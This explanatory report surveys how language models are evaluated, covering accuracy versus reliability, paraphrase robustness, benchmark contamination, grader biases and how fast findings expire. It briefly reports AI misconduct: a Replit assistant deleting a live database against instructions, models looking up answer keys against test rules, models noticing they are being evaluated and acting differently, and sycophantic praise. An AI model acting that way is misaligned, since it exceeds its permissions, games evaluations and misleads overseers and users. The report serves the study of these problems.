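The method could have made the sourcing look worse than it was. Oumi's software compared each overview with the passages that Google's links pointed to, but Google's model may have used other parts of those pages, or pages it did not list. Oumi used a language model to judge whether the passages supported each overview, and checked its judgments by hand for only 25 accurate overviews. The model made few mistakes on these, but such a small sample cannot rule out a moderate error rate.

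beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes The New York Times' estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is simple. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as the test questions, which came from SimpleQA. Google objected that these questions do not resemble what people actually search for. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate, since many people are only looking for a shop's website or tomorrow's weather. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, however, there would be about half a million wrong answers an hour.

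### Invented citations in court

Some lawyers cite cases that do not exist, even though they have a professional duty to check what they submit and looking up a case usually takes a few minutes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists court decisions where a party relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. The parties include lawyers, expert witnesses and people representing themselves. As of June 2025, the earliest decision listed was *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, which concerned a person without a lawyer. It dates from 14 June 2023, eight days before the much better-known *Mata v. Avianca*.

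The database had 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, as the software company Vaquill reports. The total had grown almost fifteenfold in 16 months, but this does not mean that language models had become more likely to invent cases, or lawyers more careless. The count depends on four things:

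cases listed = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share of those discovered × share of discoveries that reach the database

The following invented figures show how the count can rise while the problem becomes less common.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with invented material | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those discovered | 20% | 40% |
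| Share of discoveries that reach the database | 50% | 50% |
| Cases listed | 100 | 400 |

The number of listed cases can quadruple even if a filing written with AI becomes half as likely to contain made-up material, because more people use AI and judges and opposing lawyers get better at spotting fakes. If courts stopped publishing such decisions, the count would level off even if made-up material became more common.

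The United States has a great many lawsuits, and its court decisions are relatively easy to search, so finding that 68% of the cases are American does not show that American lawyers check less than lawyers elsewhere.

Invented material has reached courts at least 2,184 times, apart from any cases that Charlotin has misclassified, and it was still reaching them more than three years after the first decisions. The true number must be higher. The missing cases probably include many in which real judgments were cited for things they do not say, which is harder to spot than citations of nonexistent judgments. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of filings, find out which ones the parties had written with AI, and check every citation against the source.

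## Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

Average accuracy measures how often a model is right, but users also need to know how consistent it is and how serious its errors are. A model that gets 90% of a test right may fail on the same questions every time or on different ones each time, and its errors may be as minor as misnaming a folder or as serious as deleting files. A system is reliable if it performs a stated task acceptably when people repeat the request, reword it or change the conditions, and if its failures are rare, limited in their effects or signalled in advance.

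*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, taken from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and similar systems. An airline's refund chatbot, for example, is consistent if the same request leads to the same decision each time. It is robust if the decision also stays the same when the customer's wording or the date format of the booking database changes. It is predictable if its confidence shows which decisions are likely to be wrong; this depends partly on calibration. It is safe, in the paper's narrow sense, if it seldom breaks the airline's rules and does little harm when it does.

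### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the airline tests two chatbots, and both handle 90% of refund requests correctly. The predictable model gets everything right except group bookings, which make up a tenth of requests and which it always gets wrong. The erratic model has a 10% chance of error on every request, whatever the request is about. If its runs are independent, its chance of getting a request right eight times in a row is

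0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

| | Predictable model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests right in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Requests right in all of eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Requests right at least once in eight runs | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Requests right by majority vote of five runs | 90% | 99% |
| Error rate once staff take over group bookings | 0% | 10% |

The airline can let the predictable model work unattended as long as staff handle the group bookings. It can't do this with the erratic model, because any customer might get the wrong refund. However, the erratic model is better for work where errors are easy to detect, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. A failed attempt wastes only a little time, and the next one will probably succeed, whereas the predictable model would fail on the same tenth of the programs every time.

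All this depends on the airline knowing that the predictable model gets group bookings wrong. If the airline doesn't know, that model is in one respect more dangerous, because a customer who asks again to make sure will get the same wrong answer.

Real models fall between these two. If a model averages 90% and repeated runs of the same task are independent, the share of tasks it gets right in all eight runs can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. A test that runs each task once cannot show where in that range the model falls.

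Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task several times and compute a score for outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. The predictable model scores 1, because its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task. The erratic model's *p* is 0.9 in the long run, so it scores 0.64. A model that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

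### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A failure rate above 1% would make it even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but cannot say that it is zero. A handy approximation is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

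To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. American roads have roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic, a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not change the chances for another. They must also resemble real use. Ideally, the tester draws them at random from the requests the system will receive. Prompts written by testers may meet neither condition. If a tester thinks of 30 questions and writes ten versions of each, the ten versions may well pass or fail together. In the worst case there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

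Testers also tend to write prompts about problems they have already thought of. If none of them thinks of group bookings, 300 successes are no evidence about group bookings. Another common mistake is to repair the failures and rerun the same 300 prompts. A clean second run shows that the repairs worked on those prompts, but the developers have now fitted the system to the test.

Few testers can run millions of trials, so the potential severity of a rare failure matters a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both get 80% of tasks right, but one sometimes misnames a folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. To capture this difference, they have a language model look for broken rules and rate the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They then multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity.

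Even this product of frequency and severity can hide rare, severe failures. An agent that breaks a rule mildly in 20% of tasks gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and an agent that does serious damage in 5% of tasks gets the same result, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure such failures.

Instructions do little to limit how severe a language model's mistakes can be. In 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete data, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

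### The same question in different words

People ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model may answer one wording correctly but not another. To measure this, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, July 2026) tested 13 models, all old by now: four from OpenAI, up to GPT-4.1, and nine open models with at most 32 billion weights. The questions came from four well-known tests: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 on common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, 989 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 152 harder mathematical problems from MATH-500.

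GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and software removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a second model checked that the two implied each other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question passed. The researchers used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that random sampling would not cause differences between answers.

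The table compares ordinary accuracy with a strict score, which gives credit for a question only if the model answered every wording of it correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, every wording | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, original wording | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 70.0 | 95.4 | 71.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
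| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 81.8 | 69.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show these changes because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right. Scoring each question by its most common result across all wordings gave 38.4%. Yet about 4.3% of the questions changed from right to wrong, and about 4.4% changed from wrong to right.

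The 24-point drop on school arithmetic is probably an overestimate. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases that had passed the filters agreed in 92.4% of cases that the meaning was the same. If the other 7.6% were faulty and the faults were spread at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase among eight, and one is enough to spoil a strict score. This could also explain why Qwen3-32B lost more points on school arithmetic than on harder mathematics.

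Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional judge, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They report that the gap between best and worst performance remained substantial. But the share of questions where GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that GPT-4.1 had mixed results on 15% of GSM8K questions, which would put the strict score at 79% or higher.

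The TruthfulQA results are better evidence because people agreed with the filters 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 still lost 18 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 12. Strict scores, which require a correct answer to every wording, also depend on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 98% chance of answering each wording correctly has only an 83% chance of answering nine wordings correctly, so strict scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

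The models often got at least one paraphrase right after failing on the original question, so Faghih and colleagues tried having a model write its own paraphrases before answering. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more right answers, but most also guessed more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no change in its wrong answers.

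### The same question in a different context

Another way to test robustness is to keep the question the same and change the text around it. In August, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (*Is This Your Final Answer?*, 2026) added a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, before a question about a record that the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added a remark that artists can release records in any year of their career.

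For each question, they collected 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with, and measured how much the mix of answers changed. They did this for 16 models on six tests covering arithmetic, statistics, common sense, facts, biographies and programming. They ran ten more models on the statistics test only.

The consistency score is calculated without checking whether the answers are right, but it was related to correctness. On SVAMP, a test of simple arithmetic, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 86.1% when the score instead measured agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged question. The two figures were 82.3% and 79.2% on SimpleQA, and 59.7% and 57.7% on high-school statistics.

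The extra sentence therefore adds some information beyond simple repetition, though not much on most tests. Wu and colleagues think it helps because a model that has not learned a fact may still repeat the same guess, and a small change to the prompt can change that guess. On high-school statistics, neither method was much better than guessing. Models answered many of that test's questions wrongly whatever sentence came first.

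### Rules in a long conversation

Users also expect a model to remember what they asked for earlier. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, October 2026) tested whether models keep to a rule as a conversation goes on. The user starts by setting a rule, such as that every answer must have exactly three bullet points. The user then asks ordinary follow-up questions on the same topic, some of which invite a longer answer, without repeating the rule. A reply passed only if it answered the current question and kept to the rule.

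The study ran 125 such checks on each of seven models, 25 at each of five points from turn 3 to turn 12. The average pass rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

| Model | Overall | Turn 3 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% |
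| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% |

Each point has 25 checks, so a difference of four percentage points amounts to one conversation. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by more than that, and it accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. But it was already failing more than a third of the checks at turn 3, so the length of the conversation cannot be the main reason for its failures.

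After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to state the rule. It could do so in 70 of the 79 cases (88.6%). A correct answer to "Do you remember my rule?" therefore gives a user little assurance that the next reply will follow it.

Longer conversations may be harder for models. In a further test with the other six models, 4 of 72 replies failed at turn 12, 3 of 72 at turn 30 and 7 of 72 at turn 50, but these are too few failures to establish a decline. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply. The models could still state those rules perfectly, so they probably failed at the counting.

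Repeating the rule to the model before it replies recovered 62% of the lost compliance and increased the amount of text by 13%. A reminder of the correct count had also helped Qwen3-8B in Serval's bookkeeping experiment. However, when the user changed the rule and the reminder was out of date, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. They never followed the old rule once the software updated the reminder.

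### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

Reliability matters more when a model can act. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The oldest models dated from early 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

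Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling. The results still varied between runs, because server load can cause tiny rounding differences in the computation.

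Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly and lagged well behind accuracy. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The four parts of reliability improved unevenly. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Consistency improved least, and even the newest agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run.

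Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the maximum for two of the three kinds of robustness. Outcome consistency can fall as a model gets better. A model that fails every task in every run scores a perfect 1, and if it improves until it succeeds half the time on every task, its score drops to 0. This may be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

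Comparing the two trends is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that agents fail when they repeat a task they can do, because that finding does not depend on the overall score. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools, and 26 tasks is a small number. An early preprint contains an error in the calculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

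Some critics argue that only accuracy needs measuring, because a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until agents are always right, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the airline's two chatbots do.

### Consistently wrong and harmlessly varied

Consistency is not good in itself, because a model can be consistently wrong. The airline's predictable model gives every group the wrong refund, and Wu and colleagues found questions on which real models behave similarly.

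Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models can be more error-prone. They measured whether a model agrees with itself when it writes something and then checks it. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is the right answer, and then fail to choose that answer. They compared the consistency of ten models with how often each repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After they adjusted for medical knowledge, a model that scored 0.2 higher on consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

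With only ten models, this result is suggestive at best. Within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes on it. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, which checks whether a model approves of its own incomplete reasoning. Some models may simply approve of whatever they wrote, which would raise their consistency scores and let mistakes through. The tests do not fully separate this tendency from real consistency, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge, but either way a model's approval of its own work is poor evidence that the work is right.

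A strict score avoids part of the problem because it gives credit only when a model is right every time, not when it repeats an error. But it works only where there is a right answer, and testers have to decide what should stay the same. Two refund decisions can be worded differently as long as the amount is the same. An agent may reach the same result by different steps, which makes its work harder to audit but can help it get around an obstacle. A chatbot that suggests names for a new café would be less useful if it gave everyone the same ten.

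## What a benchmark score can show

A benchmark, such as SimpleQA, HalluHard or τ-bench, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score describes only how one version of a model did on those tasks, with the tester's instructions and grading method. People usually draw a wider conclusion from it, for instance that the model reasons well or knows medicine. That conclusion can be wrong because of the questions, the instructions or the grading, or because the model has since changed.

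### Choosing the questions

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and a supplier reports that its model got 90% on 200 multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam for pharmacists. Whether the score should impress the chain depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. The exam states every relevant fact and offers four options, so it doesn't test whether the model would ask about blood thinners that a customer forgot to mention, as a good pharmacist would.

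The exam works fairly well for people because those who pass have usually learned the skills it doesn't test while studying. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue that we learn "almost nothing" from such exams about language models, which did not learn that way. This is a fair warning about models that pass, but it goes too far for those that fail, since a model that cannot pick the safe dose from four options should not be advising anybody.

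In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published *Measuring What Matters*, a systematic review in which 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

The lack of statistics matters because small gaps between models are often due to chance. With 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a model that scores 87% may be just as good. Larger tests have smaller margins. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an estimate of 1 to 1.5% for LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

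Answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang et al., 2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge and found correct answers that the keys counted as wrong. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India overtook it in 2023. A model with current information therefore scores lower on that question than one with old information.

### Questions the model has seen before

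A model's training text may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score a great deal. If a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and can work out half of the rest, it scores 70%, but it would score only 50% on new questions.

Outsiders can rarely search the training text, so they look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test problems. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, in one set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved all of those published before 5 September 2021 and none of those published later. The model's training text ended at about that time. A gradual rise in difficulty would not produce such a sudden drop. *Large Language Models* reports similar sharp drops for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models on problems from the website LeetCode. Narayanan and Kapoor say outsiders cannot be sure whether GPT-4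 had memorised the answers to the bar and medical exams it passed.

Testers can avoid some contamination by using only problems published after a model's training ended. This leaves fewer problems, which widens the margin of error, and it works only until developers train the next model.

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of programming ability, had both contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. For each one, the model changes the project's code, and a program runs tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

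A test can reject a correct solution if, for instance, it requires a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Such tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the final score is hard to interpret. If a tenth of the problems have such tests, a model that works only from the bug reports can score at most about 90%, and a model that scores 95% was probably trained on some of the expected solutions. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could mean that the model has memorized more solutions.

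A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes this problem in SciConBench, a set of about 9,110 scientific questions. The correct answers come from Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarise all the studies on a medical question. The model is supposed to find the studies and reach its own conclusion. According to the logs, models searched for the Cochrane reviews against their instructions. A correct answer found this way shows only that the model can find and copy a conclusion, which is much easier than weighing dozens of conflicting studies.

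Jung and colleagues keep adding questions from new reviews, which reduces the chance that a model saw the material in training. A model with web search can still find the reviews, because they are already online when the questions enter the test.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which Jung calls "evaluation awareness", so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

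### The prime-number test

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed within three months. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, they asked whether a number such as 17,077 was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

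Many users had been complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm this. The task also looked like a good test of reasoning, since you could check by hand whether 17,077 is prime by dividing it by each of the 31 primes below its square root, which is just under 131.

Narayanan and Kapoor showed that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "prime" each time, without doing any arithmetic. They tried composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, and found that the March version of GPT-4 usually called those prime too. The June version usually answered "composite", whether the number was prime or not. The models often described the steps for checking a number without carrying them out. According to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head*, Narayanan thought the researchers had mistaken mimicry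 for reasoning.

| How the model answers | Score if all numbers are prime | Score if half are prime |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Correctly works out each number | 100% | 100% |

The test contained only primes, so it measured how often each version answered "prime". GPT-4's default answer changed from "prime" to "composite", and GPT-3.5's changed from "composite" to "prime". Neither change shows whether the model became better or worse at telling primes from composites.

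In a later version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell between March and June, from 84% to 51%. The June result is about what a model would get by always answering "composite", and the March result is much better than that. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right (2 × 84 − 97.6). This fits poorly with what Narayanan and Kapoor found for composites. One possible reason is the choice of numbers, since 17,078 is easy to recognise as composite because it is even, while 17,063 (113 × 151) takes some work.

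So part of the fall was probably real, at least for that prompt. The researchers linked it to the June version, which less often followed the instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor thought GPT-4 still had the ability, but that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. Even so, the change could have caused problems for companies whose software relied on the old prompt.

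Fortune (2023) added another error when it wrote that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17,077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. The percentage covered many different numbers, and 17,077 was only an example.

A question's format can also produce answers that users would rarely see. A 2023 study of ChatGPT's political leanings gave it statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study used multiple-choice questions and another trick that forced the model to give an opinion. If a chatbot usually declines to take sides, its forced answers are weak evidence of how it affects its users.

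### Grading by a fixed answer

Comparing an output with a fixed answer takes little work and gives the same result every time. The test's author decides in advance which answers earn credit, including whether "I don't know" earns any. However, a program may reject a good answer because of its form. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also tested whether the models' code would run, and GPT-4 did much worse in June than in March. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window displays as a box. The code failed the test because it would not run with the marks in place, although a user could have deleted them in a few seconds.

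Comparing a model's output with a fixed answer is of little use when the task is to write a letter of condolence or explain why the sky is blue. For tasks like these, testers ask people or another language model to judge the output.

### Grading by people

People can recognise a good answer that nobody wrote down in advance, but they cost more, often miss errors in fluent text and may change their standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied changing standards using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request and compare answers from two models. They can vote for one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

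The researchers used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions from visitors may not explain the rise, because the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy requests in English. It rose for models whose answers stayed about the same length too, which makes a hidden change in how companies ran them less likely. The public data do not include the text of the requests, so the researchers had to rely on labels for difficulty and subject and may have missed some change in the questions.

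Voters seem to have become stricter. Among those whose votes spanned at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The site identifies voters by network address, however, so one "voter" may be everyone in an office. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month, presumably because they had used better models elsewhere.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. When people preferred one of the two answers, they chose the stronger model's about as often in August 2024 as in January. People apparently find it easier to apply a steady standard when comparing two answers than when deciding whether an answer is good enough.

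The models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. A company that tracked user satisfaction only by this share would have seen no progress if its model had improved at the typical pace, and a decline if it had left its model unchanged.

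Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old, unchanged models in the test as a reference. If complaints about those rise by five points, a five-point rise for another model probably comes from a change in the judges. When they corrected each model's trend this way, using only votes on other models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### Grading by another model

A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, and HalluHard, AA-Omniscience and many other tests depend on one. The usual check is how often the model's verdicts match people's. *Large Language Models* reports that agreement fell towards 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality, while chance alone would give about 50%. A model judge is therefore less reliable for comparing similar models, which is when a buyer most needs help choosing.

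Model judges can also favour the answer presented first, or the longer one. Testers can correct for order by repeating each comparison with the answers swapped and discarding verdicts that change. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

Language models used as judges also tend to prefer their own text. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested newer models and found that this preference was among the few published findings that had grown stronger. Suppose a company compares its new model with an equally good rival on 1,000 requests. An impartial judge would give each 500 wins. If the company uses its own model as the judge, and self-preference reverses a tenth of the verdicts that should have gone to the rival, the company's model wins by 550 to 450. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct this bias.

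When a language model judges answers, its preference for its own is a bias only if they are no better than the others. A strong model's answers may be better, so testers need some human judgments or some questions with known answers to find out. Using a judge from a company that made none of the models being compared avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may not remove the bias entirely, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output.

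### From a dated score to a claim about all models

A benchmark score describes one version of a model at one time, but readers often remember it as a fact about language models in general. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a dated test result that becomes "Large language models achieve 68%". The paper proposes the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion still holds after models and the systems around them change. A ranking of models may be out of date after one release, whereas a finding about whether students trust chatbots may hold for years.

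Slow publishing makes this worse. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 paper in PLOS One that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The paper acknowledges this limitation in its discussion, but someone who reads only the conclusion would miss it.

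A score also does not carry over to the next version of the same model. *The Moving Target* compared three generations of each of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed from one generation to the next by clearly more than chance would explain.

Often nobody can repeat the original test, because the developer has withdrawn the model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a research team audits its own work on how models interpret the structure of a prompt. By 17 August 2026, ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) includes a category for papers that appeared after their model was retired.

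A more basic problem was that only one of the seven claims and assumptions the team checked in its audit remained strongly supported. The team found every fault by re-examining data it already had, so withdrawn models were not the cause.

### How long findings last

Three years later, Zou, a co-author of the prime-number study, and Owen Queen, also at Stanford, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They published the results on 2 November 2026. The findings dated from late 2022 to late 2025. Eight developers had released the models, both large and small, between July 2024 and September 2026.

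For each finding, the researchers used the original set-up and fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then read off the effect at the end of September 2026 and compared it with the one in the original paper:

relative effect size = effect on the trend line in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

A relative effect size of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding has expired if the value is 0.2 or less. Suppose a 2023 paper found that a misleading remark lowered accuracy by 30 points. If the trend line now gives a drop of 4.5 points, the relative effect size is 0.15, and the finding has expired. If the drop were 9 points, the value would be 0.3, and the finding would still hold in a weaker form.

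| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing references; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Losing track of instructions over several turns; inventing software packages; judges' preference for longer answers; some social biases |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
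| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges' preference for their own text; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven random numbers |

Findings that became outdated did so about 16 months after publication on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. A tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematical problems lasted about a month and a half, while a tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

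Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of ability, which developers have good reason to fix. Of the three findings that grew stronger, two are about what a model favours. Training on users' ratings may even encourage flattering praise, as it seems to have done in GPT-4o. The third is about random numbers. A model asked repeatedly for a random number from 1 to 10 should choose each number about a tenth of the time, but newer models are further from this than older ones.

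Newer models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but their praise depends more on what the user already likes. A benchmark that measured only the first kind of sycophancy would make the problem look nearly solved, even though a user asking for an opinion on her novel could be getting worse advice than before.

### The case of invented references

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked up every work it cited, and 55% did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models and found that some, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented references, although others still did. Turner interprets their figures as showing that the leading models invent few or no references.

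Results for legal citations are less encouraging, at least for models from 2025. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks, which produced over 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. That model is about a year old, and the free version is not the best that OpenAI offers, but many people use free versions. At that rate, a legal brief with 15 citations would contain about one fake citation on average.

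Invented references in published papers have become more common, while the best models have nearly stopped producing them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 contained about 147,000 references to works that do not exist. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two studies by a Columbia University team. In PubMed, a database of medical research, one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In science, engineering and computing, the rate was one in 435 in early 2026, up from one in 1,600.

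The number of errors in published papers can rise even as models improve, as with invented citations in court, because more people use the models. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia, says wider use is probably the reason, and notes that some people use older models. Papers are also published some time after they are written. A benchmark of the latest models therefore cannot show how many errors reach readers.

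### What "expired" leaves open

Queen and Zou's rule for expiry is relative, so a finding can expire while much of the problem remains. If the original rate was 55%, the finding counts as expired once the rate falls to 11%. GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% would have qualified if it had come from the same test, but no court would accept that rate. A finding can also expire while some models still show the full effect, because the rule uses a trend line through all 20 models, so anyone choosing a model needs the result for that model.

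The researchers also chose the 50 findings from widely cited ones rather than at random. People tend to cite striking results, which may have been partly luck or may have embarrassed developers into fixing the weaknesses quickly. Obscure weaknesses could last longer. Even in a random sample of 50, a share of 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

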